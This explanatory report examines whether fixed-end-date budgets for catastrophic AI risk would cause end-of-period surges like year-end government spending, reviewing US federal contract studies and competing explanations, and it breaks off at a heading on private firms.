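# Year-end spending surges and what they imply for AI risk budgets with a fixed end date

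## What is an AI risk budget with a fixed end date?

A risk budget for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit on the total estimated probability of catastrophe that a developer, or a group of developers, may cause over a stated period. If the period has a fixed end date, say 31 December, the developer loses any unused part of the limit on that date, and a new period begins with a full limit. Nobody appears to operate such a budget today, but some proposals for regulating AI contain parts of the idea. Many governments budget their money on the same annual pattern, which tends to produce heavy spending in the last weeks of the year.

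A catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes very large harm, or helps somebody cause it. How large the harm must be depends on the definition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set a fairly low threshold in a draft bill it circulated among US lawmakers in October 2026: death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a biological weapon, an AI beyond human control or a cyberattack, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how to slow AI development, counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

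Even that event is hard to define precisely. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offers markers that range from early (a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre) to late (more than a billion people are dead). The late markers are easier to agree on, but by then governments may have lost the power to step in. An authority that writes a risk budget has to pick one of these events first, because a 1% chance of fifty deaths is a far smaller risk than a 1% chance of human extinction.

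### Thresholds for single models

Most existing rules use risk thresholds, which are levels of risk above which a developer must not proceed or must first add safeguards. Older industries write theirs as a probability of a defined harm per unit of exposure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

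Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, mostly set capability thresholds instead. These are levels of performance, for instance at finding software vulnerabilities, that trigger specific safeguards once a model reaches them. The thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, but as Ziosi and colleagues point out, capability leaves out much of what determines whether harm follows, such as who is trying to misuse the model. OpenAI's framework, for example, scored 16% for setting a risk tolerance in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), because it describes some implicitly unacceptable scenarios but doesn't state a maximum risk as a probability and a severity.

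The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes somewhat further. Signatories must define measurable tiers of acceptable systemic risk before they assess a model, and may release it only if every systemic risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that setting the tiers early keeps a provider from accepting more risk just before a release. But the tiers are still based on model capabilities, and each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. By contrast, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts, found general agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. It remained unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

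All of these rules apply to models one at a time, and none requires anyone to keep a total of the risk across models. The same is true of Anthropic's draft bill. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk, with a judge's approval.

The total risk can get large even when every model stays under its threshold. Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 0.5% per model, and a developer releases twelve models in a year, each with a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is about 3.5%, seven times the threshold. Ziosi and colleagues raise the related worry that absolute risk may climb undetected across the whole industry if developers compare each new model only with earlier models or competitors'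 models. They list the accumulation of risk as an open problem.

### The ledger

A budget addresses that problem because the authority adds up the risk of many activities and limits the total. The simplest version works like a bank account that the authority refills once a year. The figures below are invented.

| Date | Event | Charge | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The window opens | none | 1.0% |
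| March | First release | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| September | Second release | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 1 December | No release | none | 0.4% |
| End of 31 December | Expiry | none | 0% |
| Next 1 January | Reset | none | 1.0% |

The allowance is the amount of risk that the budget makes available in one window, here 1.0%. A charge is the estimated risk that the authority deducts for a release or other activity. The window is fixed because it runs between set calendar dates, whereas a rolling window would always cover the last twelve months. Slack is the allowance left unused near the end of the window, which for this developer is 0.4% on 1 December. Under the expiry rule, the developer loses its slack at the end of 31 December. A rule that let the developer carry the slack into the next year would be a rollover. The reset comes on 1 January, when a new window opens with a full allowance.

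The slack in this ledger is larger than either of the year's charges, so in December the developer could release a model a third riskier than anything it released earlier that year and still comply. The limit also applies to each calendar year separately, so a developer that uses 0.4% in the last week of December and 1.0% in the first week of January takes on 1.4% in two weeks without exceeding either year's budget.

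The ledger also simplifies by recording the whole risk of a release on the day of release, when risk arrives in at least two ways. Gan, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, separates the danger of having a model in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on how much capability increases. A ledger based on this distinction would record some risk every month for each model in service and further risk for each advance, so a developer with models in service would use up some of its budget even in a year when it released nothing.

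A working budget also needs somebody to supply quantitative estimates of risk for the charge column. The AI Futures Project would have a panel of outside assessors, with the same access as employees, make these estimates, and would take a weighted average of them. Outside assessments already exist, but the project notes that the risk report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative estimates.

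### Why the charges can be added

Strictly speaking, probabilities do not add. If two releases carry independent risks p and q, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is p + q − pq, because plain addition counts twice the case in which both go wrong. For small risks the correction is tiny. With p and q both at 0.3%, the sum is 0.6% and the exact figure is 0.5991%. Ten charges of 0.1% add up to the full allowance of 1.0%, against an exact 0.9955%. Addition also errs on the cautious side: whether or not the risks are independent, the chance that at least one release goes wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. (It can exceed the sum of the *estimates*, if the estimates are too low. An assessor who writes 0.3% where the truth is 3% does far more damage to the ledger than the missing correction does.)

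Adding probabilities becomes inaccurate when the risks are larger. Gan uses a hazard rate, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe in a world that has so far escaped one. Hazards add exactly, and a cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−H). At 0.01 a month, a year's cumulative hazard is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%. Three companies that each ran a hazard of 0.01 a month for eighteen months would accumulate a hazard of 0.54, which corresponds to a probability of about 42%, not 54%. An authority with an allowance that large should track hazards, but at 1.0% a year it can simply add probabilities.

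### Budgets that people have proposed

The idea of deducting risk from a budget is about a decade old. *Risk Contracts*, a post from around 2016 on the forum LessWrong whose subtitle calls it a crackpot idea, gives a person an initial budget of 5 × 10⁻¹², a five-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world. The holder subtracts the risk of every action and must never let the budget fall below zero. Holders may trade parts of their budgets, much as firms trade carbon permits, but a seller must first deduct the chance that the buyer will break the rules. Anyone who builds a new intelligent agent must give it a share of their own budget.

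Commenters on the post raised two objections that any risk budget has to meet. One commenter complained that the scheme subtracts probabilities where it should multiply them. Seven rounds of Russian roulette would use up 7/6 of a full budget, although the chance of dying in seven rounds is only about 72%. The post's author replied, correctly, that the difference is negligible for small probabilities, as the ledger shows.

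The other objection was that a risk budget replenishes itself. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday and comes home unharmed has lost nothing by Saturday, and has their whole future to risk again. This seems correct as advice to the survivor, but it doesn't help an authority that wants to promise the public, on 1 January, a year with at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, because the March and September releases both still lie ahead. A yearly reset is an odd compromise between the two views, since past charges count in full until 31 December and not at all from the next morning. *Risk Contracts* has no time window and no reset, so a holder can keep unused budget for later and has no deadline for using it.

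Other proposals set a risk budget but don't track how much of it has been used. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want developers to state a risk tolerance, preferably as probability times severity per unit of time. For harms whose severity is hard to measure, they would accept a probability attached to a described scenario, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They then translate the tolerance into pairs of thresholds, one for what a model can do and one for how well the safeguards must work, with the aim of keeping risk below the tolerance at all times. Releases don't use up the tolerance as they would an annual allowance, even though it is stated per unit of time. Campos and colleagues added that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance at the time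 of writing.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use "risk budget" in another sense. They divide an AI system's allowable risk among its datasets, hardware and models, and propose software that continuously estimates how much of its share each component is using. If an operator replaces a bad dataset with a better one, that share frees up immediately. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an unsigned web page that borrows methods from finance and nuclear safety, also divides risk among the parts of a system. A December deadline would have no meaning in either scheme, because both allocate risk by component rather than by period.

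The closest match to an AI risk budget with a fixed end date is the fourth and most demanding option in the AI Futures Project's proposals, a rule such as "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month". The group derived the figure from an example in which a full-speed run from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task takes a year and a half and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might lower that chance to around 40%, which averages roughly 1% per month for each of three frontier companies. The project calls this level enormously high compared with the aviation standard.

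The rule can be read either as a limit on the rate of risk or as a monthly budget. Gan treats it as a ceiling on the monthly hazard and finds that such a ceiling restrains the total only loosely. In Gan's scenario, a company that stayed at the ceiling for the full 30 months allowed would reach a 77.2% probability of catastrophe, although the simulated policies that respect the ceiling reach 8% or less. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard "would bound the probability directly". If the rule is instead read as an allowance for each calendar month, it has a fixed window, a limit and a reset. Some of that allowance would probably go unused in a typical early month, because the AI Futures Project expects early months to carry less risk than later ones and would therefore set the monthly maximum above the 1% average. The project does not say what should happen to the remainder.

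That seems to be the closest anyone has come. A short search of research preprints, and of news from October 2026 onwards, found no developer, regulator or standard that runs a catastrophic risk budget over calendar periods. A company might keep one privately, and a longer search might find one, but for now the fixed-window risk budget is a possible design with no known track record. Evidence about how developers would behave under it has to come from theory and from other things that people ration by the calendar, especially money.

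Public agencies often rush to spend money that is about to expire. Would AI developers do the same with risk?

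## How large is the year-end surge in government spending, and is the money spent worse?

The best evidence comes from the United States, where most federal agencies have to commit their annual money by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September or return it to the Treasury. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2013), Liebman and Mahoney collected nearly every unclassified federal contract from fiscal years 2004 to 2009 and sorted them by week. There were 14.6 million contracts, worth $2.6 trillion.

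An even spread would put 1.9% of the money in each week. The last week of the year took 8.7%, which is 4.9 times the average for the other weeks, and the last month took 16.5%, about twice its even share. The last week's share moved between 6.5% and 11.5% from year to year. By number of contracts it was only 3.5%, so the late contracts were larger than average. (These figures come from the January 2018 revision of the working paper. The article that Liebman and Mahoney (2017) published under the same title in the *American Economic Review* also gives 4.9, and differs slightly on quality.)

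Having a few more hours before the deadline seems to increase spending. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that at 9pm every 30 September he got a call from the East Coast, where the fiscal year had just ended, asking whether he could use some money in the three hours he had left. Consistent with his account, offices in the Pacific time zone put a 75% larger share of their annual spending into contracts under $100,000 on the last day than offices in the Eastern zone did. There was no such gap for larger contracts, which need more oversight, or on earlier days of that week.

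Spending also jumps in the first week of the new year, mostly from property leases and service contracts that renew annually. The jump therefore isn't evidence of the rush after a reset that the ledger in the previous section allows, in which agencies hold purchases back until the new money arrives.

### The surge since 2009

The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, found that the pattern persisted in federal contract spending from fiscal 2003 to 2015. On average over those years, all but one department spent more than a twelfth of its annual contract money in September (Fichtner and Michel, 2016, *Curbing the Surge in Year-End Federal Government Spending*). In September 2015, the State Department committed 34.9% of its contract money for the year, and the Department of Energy 5.7%.

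In September 2025 the Pentagon spent $93.4 billion on contracts and grants, more than any federal agency had ever spent in a month (Khurshudyan 2026, *‘Use it or lose it’*, CNN). The figure comes from the watchdog Open the Books, whose report *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners* puts $50.1 billion of it in the last five working days. Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) gives $521 billion of Defense contracts for the whole year, which would make September about 18% of the year and the last five working days about 10%. Both ratios are a little too high because the September figures include grants and the annual total doesn't. Liebman and Mahoney found that the Defense Department's shares in 2004 to 2009 were 16.0% for the last month and 8.6% for the last week, so as a share of the year, September 2025 looks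 much like the Septembers of that period.

Part of the 2025 surge may have come from late budgets. Congress kept the government on stopgap funding that year, and Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told CNN that this probably held back Pentagon spending in the first six months. Liebman and Mahoney found that in earlier years a ten-week delay in passing the budget, roughly the average at the time, added about 1 percentage point to a last-week share of 9%, so most of the surge would happen even if budgets passed on time.

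Civilian agencies committed $103.6 billion of their $277.2 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nondefense Contract Spending Fell in Fiscal 2025* (2025). That is 37% of the year's total, but the share is inflated because the administration was cancelling contracts in the previous quarter. The end of fiscal 2024 gives a cleaner figure: civilian agencies committed $13.1 billion in the last four days of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Contractors Prepare to Weather Uncertain New Fiscal Year Start* (2025). That is about four times what they would have committed in four days at an even pace.

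Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, and its figures are still incomplete. Bloomberg Government projects that federal contracts will pass $1 trillion for the first time, up from $808 billion the year before, according to Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026). Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026) reported that the Pentagon committed an estimated $60 billion from a budget reconciliation law between late July and the end of the fiscal year. That law is outside the annual budget, so the money may not have faced the same deadline. The Pentagon publishes its contract data after a 90-day delay, so nobody outside it can work out September's share before January 2027.

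### What agencies buy in the last week

Most government spending can't surge at year-end. In the period Liebman and Mahoney studied, 65% of the federal budget went on interest and on mandatory programmes, which don't depend on annual budgets. Another 13% went on staff pay, and few managers will hire somebody in September just to use up money, because the salary continues into the next year. Purchases from private suppliers, which can surge, were 15.3% of federal spending in 2009. The surge is very uneven even among purchases, as this selection from Liebman and Mahoney's data shows.

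| Purchase | Share in last month | Share in last week |
|---|---|---|
| Construction of buildings and facilities | 40.9% | 28.6% |
| Repair and alteration of property | 34.8% | 20.1% |
| Furniture | 37.3% | 18.4% |
| IT equipment | 29.2% | 14.9% |
| Research and development | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Guided missiles | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Aircraft and airframe parts | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Medical services | 4.9% | 1.7% |
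| Fuels and lubricants | 13.2% | 0.7% |
| All contracts | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Even spread | 8.3% | 1.9% |

The purchases at the top are ones an agency can make in March or September without much consequence. A building always needs some repair, and old desks will last another few months.

Fuel is at the bottom because the law lets an agency use a year's money only for the genuine needs of that year, so it can't stock up for the next one. The textbook violation is ordering gasoline three days before the year ends, for monthly delivery throughout the following year. The rule is looser for work that can't sensibly be divided between years, such as construction. An agency can sign a construction contract in September even if the contractor will do much of the work after the deadline.

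Weapons systems show little surge for a different reason. The military plans them years ahead, and Congress often gives it more than a year to commit the money. Without a September deadline, it has much less reason to hurry. Still, missile spending in the last week of the fiscal year was nearly twice what it would have been if spread evenly over the year.

The size of the surge therefore depends on how freely the holder of the money can choose what to buy and when. The current-needs rule limits that freedom, so the surge would presumably be larger without it. The simple risk ledger in the previous section has no equivalent rule, so a developer could charge any release to the budget left unused in December.

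### Are the late projects worse?

A surge isn't necessarily wasteful, because a careful manager may keep a reserve until the year's needs are clear and then spend it on things that were worth buying all along. McGinn told CNN that agencies typically save bulk orders of furniture and technology for September. Fichtner and Michel report that Robert Behn of Harvard has argued that the surge may even be socially optimal. They also describe a 1998 review in which auditors at what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked through more than 3,200 inspectors' reports and found only one that linked bad contracting to heavy year-end spending. The auditors cautioned, however, that many agencies had not reported their spending properly.

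Liebman and Mahoney measured quality across many agencies using the IT Dashboard, a public website on which the government rates its major technology projects. They used the March 2010 ratings of 686 projects worth $130 billion and dated each project by its first contract. IT spending surges more at year-end than most spending does, with 12.3% of the dollars and 14.0% of the projects starting in the last week of the fiscal year.

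Each project has an overall rating from 0 to 10. The rating is the average of a score for staying within budget, a score for keeping to schedule, and an evaluation by the agency's chief information officer (CIO), who is responsible for its technology. If the CIO's score is lower than that average, it becomes the overall rating.

Projects rated below 4 received 48.7% of the dollars that agencies committed in the last week of the year, against 8.6% in the rest of the year. These figures are shares of dollars, but people easily misread them as shares of projects. (The American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), a summary of the published article, makes this mistake with a related pair of figures.) By number of projects, 10.6% of the last-week group rated below 4, against 5.7% of the others. The last-week group had 94 projects, so 10.6% is ten projects, and those ten held nearly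 half of the week's money. A few very large low-rated projects account for most of the difference between the two comparisons.

Liebman and Mahoney also estimated that, weighting projects by dollars, the odds of a lower rating (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) are 2.2 to 5.6 times as high in the last week of the year. The low figure compares projects that began in the same year, and the high one also holds constant the agency and the type of project. Counting every project equally gives about 1.8 times. The estimate is 5.6 times for projects of $62 million or more and about 1.7 times for smaller ones, though the latter is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The range of 2.2 to 5.6 has been in the working paper since the 2013 version. The American Economic Association gives "at least 2.3 times" for the published article, which is nearly the same as the low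 figure.

It isn't clear why large projects should suffer more. Liebman and Mahoney suggest that small projects are more often standard products, with less to go wrong, while a large project started in a hurry may be one of a kind.

A bigger worry is that the whole effect comes from the chief information officers' ratings. Neither the cost score nor the schedule score is reliably lower for last-week projects, whereas the odds of a higher score from the officer are only a sixth as large. One reasonable explanation is that agencies can reset a project's milestones after missing them, so a troubled project can look on schedule on the Dashboard, while the officers are supposed to take that history into account. Still, the result rests on expert opinion, and an officer who remembers the September rush might mark a project down for that alone. Liebman and Mahoney checked for this by comparing officers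 who had been at their agency for more than three years with newer ones, who were less likely to have seen the project begin. The drop was similar in both groups, which counts against that kind of bias.

The sample leaves out projects that had already finished or been cancelled. This probably hides some of the problem, because the worst year-end projects are the most likely to have been cancelled and the best earlier ones are the most likely to have finished.

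Federal contracts as a whole also show some signs of haste. The share that agencies opened to competition but that drew only one bid rises by 1.7 percentage points in the last week, on a base of 20%, which fits with agencies leaving suppliers less time to bid. But the use of contracts with no competition hardly changes, and agencies sign fewer contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, which expose the government to open-ended bills. These changes are too small to explain a gap of 48.7% against 8.6%.

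### The analysis that found no drop

*Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste* (Fichtner and Albanese, 2018), a Mercatus Center study, returned to the IT Dashboard with data from fiscal 2014 to 2017 and found no obvious sign that year-end projects were worse. Of the 208 projects, 57 began in the last month of a fiscal year. Chief information officers rated these slightly higher than the others, 4.11 out of 5 against 3.90, a difference that was borderline statistically significant. Starting in the last month had almost no correlation with delays or cost overruns.

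Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Fichtner and Albanese compared the last month with the rest of the year, whereas Liebman and Mahoney's main result is about the last week. For the last month, Liebman and Mahoney also found only a moderate drop. Fichtner and Albanese also counted every project equally, which hides a problem concentrated in a few very large projects. If Liebman and Mahoney's unweighted rates held exactly in the newer data, six of the 57 late projects would rate poorly instead of three, a difference too small to detect reliably with ratings this noisy.

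The ratings are noisy. Fichtner and Albanese point out that when the GAO examined 25 Defense Department programmes in 2016, it judged that the chief information officers had understated the risk in 19 of them. This is also a problem for Liebman and Mahoney, but only if officers are more lenient at some times of year than at others. The cost data are worse. One activity in the 2014 to 2017 records is recorded as 86 million percent over its planned cost, which is almost certainly an error, and a few entries like that can dominate a correlation.

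Fichtner and Albanese also looked at about 32,000 contracts at the State and Energy departments, and again found almost no relationship between the number of bidders and whether a contract was awarded in the last month of the fiscal year. But 383 of the State Department contracts are listed with 999 bidders each, which looks like a placeholder. These entries raise the department's average to 24 bidders, while the median is 3.

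Fichtner and Albanese acknowledge most of these limits. They suggest that later work should look at the final days or weeks, and that a few contracts may cause most of the waste, which is close to what Liebman and Mahoney's data show. Fichtner and Albanese's analysis is a good reason not to claim that everything an agency buys in September is poor, but it is little evidence against the narrower claim that some large technology projects signed in the last week turn out badly. That narrower claim is based on one kind of purchase and one snapshot of ratings from 2010, and it would be more convincing if somebody repeated the weighted, last-week comparison on newer data.

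### Outside the United States

Governments outside the United States also spend more at the end of the year. In the countries with data where the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development invests, which are mainly formerly communist, governments spend 76% more in December than in an average earlier month, according to Piilmann, Plekhanov and Ahunov, in *Do governments go Christmas shopping?*. In Estonia, spending on health, education and social security stays level, while investment and military spending rise at the end of the year. This resembles the American split between fixed and movable purchases.

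The same note says the United States has no year-end spike, but it looks at total government spending, and the procurement surge is too small a part of that to stand out. If 15.3% of the budget goes on purchases, 16.5% of those purchases fall in September, and everything else is level, September's total is only about 17% above the average for the other eleven months. The rise in monthly totals would be even smaller, because Liebman and Mahoney count a contract on the day the agency signs it, whereas monthly totals usually record payments, and the government pays for a building over months or years.

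A December spike could also have causes unrelated to expiring budgets. Many governments pay a Christmas bonus, which Piilmann and colleagues think might explain one fifth to two fifths of the spike. Ministries may also hold back spending until they know how much tax has come in. To isolate the effect of the fiscal year, a researcher needs governments whose fiscal years end on different dates.

*December Fever in Public Finance* (Eichenauer 2020) uses daily records of the payments that 27 rich countries made to World Bank funds between 2002 and 2013. Each donor's payments rise as its own fiscal year closes. If Christmas or the bank's calendar drove the timing, all the donors would bunch their payments at the same time of year. Eichenauer therefore concludes that the end of the fiscal year causes the spike.

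These payments can't show whether late money is spent worse. Many of them go into trust funds, which have no annual deadline, so the bank can spend the money carefully later. Eichenauer makes this point in an earlier draft, *December fever in public finance* (2016). In effect, the donors legally keep money that would otherwise expire.

In both versions of the study, the spike is smaller in countries with better administration. Piilmann and colleagues find a similar correlation among the EBRD's countries, though a correlation across so few governments is weak evidence by itself. Eichenauer also finds that donors pay in less at the end of the year after unexpected demands, presumably because they have less money left over.

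## Why does money that expires get spent in a rush?

An agency that loses its unspent money on 30 September has a reason to spend all of it by then. It could do that by spending evenly from October onwards, so a full explanation also has to cover why so much is left in September. Liebman and Mahoney explain both with a small model in which a sensible agency, with no lazy staff or pet projects, holds money back early in the year and then spends some of it badly.

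### Holding back and letting go

In the model, Congress gives the agency a budget B for the year, which is divided into two halves. At the start of each half, the agency learns how valuable spending is in that half. An influenza outbreak would raise the value, for example, and so would a fall in construction prices, because the same money would then buy more. During the first half, the agency can only guess how valuable spending will be in the second.

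Spending has diminishing returns within each half, because the agency buys the most useful things first and its contracting staff have less time for each contract when they have many to sign. Any money left at the end of the second half goes back to the Treasury.

Spending x in one half of the year is worth α·v(x), where α is the value the agency has learned for that half and v rises more and more slowly as x grows. The agency picks x₁ and x₂ to maximize α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂]v(x₂), with x₁ + x₂ no greater than the budget B. E[α₂] is the average value it expects in the second half.

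An agency keeps a reserve in the first half of the year in case something urgent comes up in the second. By the second half it has nothing left to save for, so it spends whatever remains, even if nothing urgent came up.

Congress values the purchases the same way the agency does, but it also counts the social cost of funds, which is what a unit of public money costs society. Liebman and Mahoney call spending wasteful when the last unit of money spent buys something worth less than that cost.

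### An example with a budget of 100

Suppose that v(x) is the natural logarithm of x, that B is 100, and that the value α in each half is either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average is then 1. With a logarithm, the last unit spent in a half is worth α/x. The agency spends in the first half until the last unit is worth as much as it would expect to get from that unit in the second half, which gives

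x₁ = 100 × α₁ / (α₁ + 1).

It therefore spends 33.3 if the first-half value is low and 60 if it is high. The average is 46.7, which leaves 53.3 for the second half. If the first-half value were always 1, the agency would spend exactly 50 in each half, so the tilt comes from the uncertainty. A good first half raises spending by 10, whereas a bad one cuts it by 16.7. (Liebman and Mahoney prove that spending responds in this lopsided way for the logarithm and several other standard functions. It can fail when returns diminish more slowly, so in general they have to assume it.)

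| First-half value | Spent in first half | Spent in second half | Second-half value | Worth of the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.5 | 0.0075 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 1.5 | 0.0225 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0375 |

Suppose the social cost of funds is 0.02, the level at which Congress would choose a budget of 100 in this example. After two low draws, the agency's last unit is worth 0.5/66.7, or 0.0075, well under half of what it costs. The agency should have stopped at 25, so 41.7 of the 66.7 it spent went on things that weren't worth the money. This happens even though Congress set the right budget given what it knew in advance.

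Across all four cases, about 27% of the second-half money buys things worth less than they cost, compared with 9% of the first-half money. The first-half waste comes from the low draw, where the agency already expects to have more money than it needs later and so lowers its standards early.

The shadow price of a limited budget is the value of one more unit, which is also what the holder gives up by using a unit now. After a low first draw, the shadow price is 0.015 in the first half, then either rises to 0.0225 or falls to 0.0075 in the second. It can fall almost to zero when the money expires, but if the agency could save the money for next year, it would stay closer to the social cost of funds because a unit would still have a use after September.

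In the example, spending is only 14% higher in the second half than in the first, whereas real agencies spend about twice as much in the last month as in an average earlier one. Liebman and Mahoney's version with twelve monthly decisions comes closer. Most of the reserve stays in place until September, because until then something urgent could still come up. They chose two numbers, one for uncertainty and one for diminishing returns, to match the size of the surge and the drop in quality, so those two matches don't test the model. But the model also reproduces the steady spending through most of the year, which they didn't build in.

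Eichenauer finds that donors pay less at year-end after unexpected demands. This is only weak evidence that they were holding money in reserve, because anyone with a fixed budget has less left after an unexpected bill, whether or not they were saving for one.

### The ratchet effect

Leftover money is worthless to an agency once it expires, and it can also hurt the agency through the ratchet effect. Congress may take an unspent balance as a sign that the agency needs less and cut its next budget. An agency that returns 40 of its 100 this year might get only 60 next year. The risk is greatest where officials base each new budget on what the agency spent in the last one.

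Politicians sometimes take an unspent balance as a sign that an agency doesn't need the money. The Justice Department may keep some of its unspent money for technology projects, and in 2008 Senator Tom Coburn criticised it for keeping money he called "unneeded".

The two-period model does not include the ratchet. In the model, Congress can tell from an agency's spending whether the first half was better or worse than usual, but it learns nothing about how much the agency needs in general. Liebman and Mahoney don't measure how strong the ratchet is in practice. It could operate even if the money didn't expire, because an agency legally allowed to keep its balance might still spend it for fear of a cut. The ratchet explains why an agency would want to spend everything, but not why it would wait until September.

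### Do officials just put the work off?

Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, argues from British data that procrastination explains the surge better than a reserve does. Spending public money properly takes effort, such as running a tender and supervising the contractor. Officials make that effort when the money goes out, but their superiors judge the use of the budget at the end of the year. Even without any uncertainty, an official who would slightly rather do the work later will leave a lot of it for the last month.

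Baumann gives three objections to the reserve explanation in a web summary of *Putting it off for later*. The most serious is that the UK began letting departments carry unspent money forward in the 1998–99 fiscal year, but the surge continued much as before. Capital spending in the final month was usually a bit more than 50% above the monthly average. If departments had been spending only to avoid losing the money, the surge should have shrunk.

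This can be reconciled with Liebman and Mahoney's model. They warn that a unit still has every reason to spend its savings if the balance goes to another part of the organisation, and a department that fears the ratchet may not carry money forward even when it is allowed to. By contrast, the American evidence suggests that rollover limits the rush, since the Justice Department has only a small year-end surge in the technology spending that it can roll over.

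Baumann's next objection is that in Northern Ireland between 2008 and 2013, the departments with the least uncertainty had the largest surges, while the reserve explanation implies they should have had the smallest. However, Baumann measures uncertainty by how much a department's spending varies early in the year, so a department with a few large planned bills would look uncertain. The relationship is also only clear for capital spending.

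The remaining objection is that the reserve explanation needs an implausible amount of uncertainty. In Liebman and Mahoney's fitted twelve-month model, a change of one standard deviation from the typical month multiplies or divides the value of spending by 5.6. Baumann says this makes the demand for a department's services many times less predictable than inflation, unemployment or interest rates. The comparison is loose, because one office's needs can change much faster than a national economy, but uncertainty of this size still seems unlikely to account for the whole surge.

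Liebman and Mahoney did test for procrastination, but in a different form. They worried that the worst contracting officers might also be the ones who put things off, in which case late projects would be bad because of who ran them. To check, they compared early and late projects from the same contracting office. An office has only about four contracting professionals on average, so this comes close to comparing the same people at different times of year.

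Across all offices, last-week projects were rated 1.00 point lower on the 0 to 10 scale. Within the same office, the drop was 0.82 points when every project counted equally and 0.66 when large projects counted for more. The 0.82 drop is about two standard errors from zero, so it is probably real. The weighted drop is less than one standard error from zero, so it is compatible with no drop. This matters because the main result on quality depends on giving large projects more weight. Liebman and Mahoney could also identify the office for only 275 of 671 projects.

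The comparison makes it less likely that bad offices explain the drop, but does not rule that out. It does not test Baumann's version, in which officials in general put work off, because each office's late projects would then look worse than its own early ones, as Liebman and Mahoney found.

So procrastination remains a plausible explanation, and officials could easily be putting work off while also holding money in reserve. The remedy depends on the cause. An official who puts work off needs a date on which somebody will check, but the money doesn't have to expire on that date.

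### Do agencies do the best projects first?

An agency might also have a fixed list of projects and work down it from best to worst. Project quality would then fall over the year without any waste, since the agency was going to do every project anyway. This ordering wouldn't produce a surge by itself, but it would if the list ended with many low-priority projects.

Liebman and Mahoney tested whether spending varies more in the last week of the year than in other weeks. In their model, the effects of luck build up over the year. An agency with few urgent needs reaches September with a lot of money and little to spend it on, while one with many has almost nothing left. Both the volume and the quality of spending should therefore vary more in the last week. They see no particular reason to expect this if agencies follow a fixed list.

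Spending and project ratings both vary more in the last week of the year than in other weeks. With lasting differences between agencies and between years removed, the standard deviation of a week's share of annual spending was 5.6 percentage points for the last week and 3.4 for other weeks. After similar adjustments, the standard deviation of project ratings was 1.9 points for the last week and 1.4 for other weeks.

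These figures are only weak evidence against a fixed list. Average spending in the last week is 4.9 times that of other weeks, and large amounts usually vary more than small ones in absolute terms. Relative to its average, spending varies less in the last week than in other weeks. A few very large failures, whatever their cause, could also widen the spread of the ratings.

The Justice Department provides better evidence because it can roll over leftover money, and its technology spending hardly surges at year-end. An agency working through a fixed list would spend on the same schedule whether or not it could keep what was left. A fixed list is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although evidence from one department can't rule it out elsewhere.

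Liebman and Mahoney's account includes part of this idea. They suggest that year-end projects are worse either because agencies save low-priority projects for the end of the year or because overworked staff give each project less attention, but they can't separate the two explanations with their data. The difference is that, in their model, the agency wouldn't have done some of those projects if it could have kept the money.

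### Do the raters remember the rush?

The evidence for the surge doesn't depend on opinion, but the drop in quality could partly reflect chief information officers giving lower ratings to projects they remember as rushed. Liebman and Mahoney discount this explanation because, they report, the drop is similar among longer- and shorter-serving officers.

The estimates are less similar than that description suggests. Last-week projects have about 14 times the odds of a lower rating among longer-serving officers, and about 3.6 times the odds among newer ones. Biased memory would produce a gap in this direction, but both estimates are so imprecise that the gap could be chance. The estimate for newer officers is also only about 1.6 standard errors from no effect, so it isn't enough on its own to establish that officers who missed the rush see a real problem. (The paper's text and its table also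 disagree about which group rated more projects.) Biased memory could therefore be exaggerating the drop, and of the three rival explanations, it is perhaps the one the published tests do least to rule out.

### Deadlines in private firms

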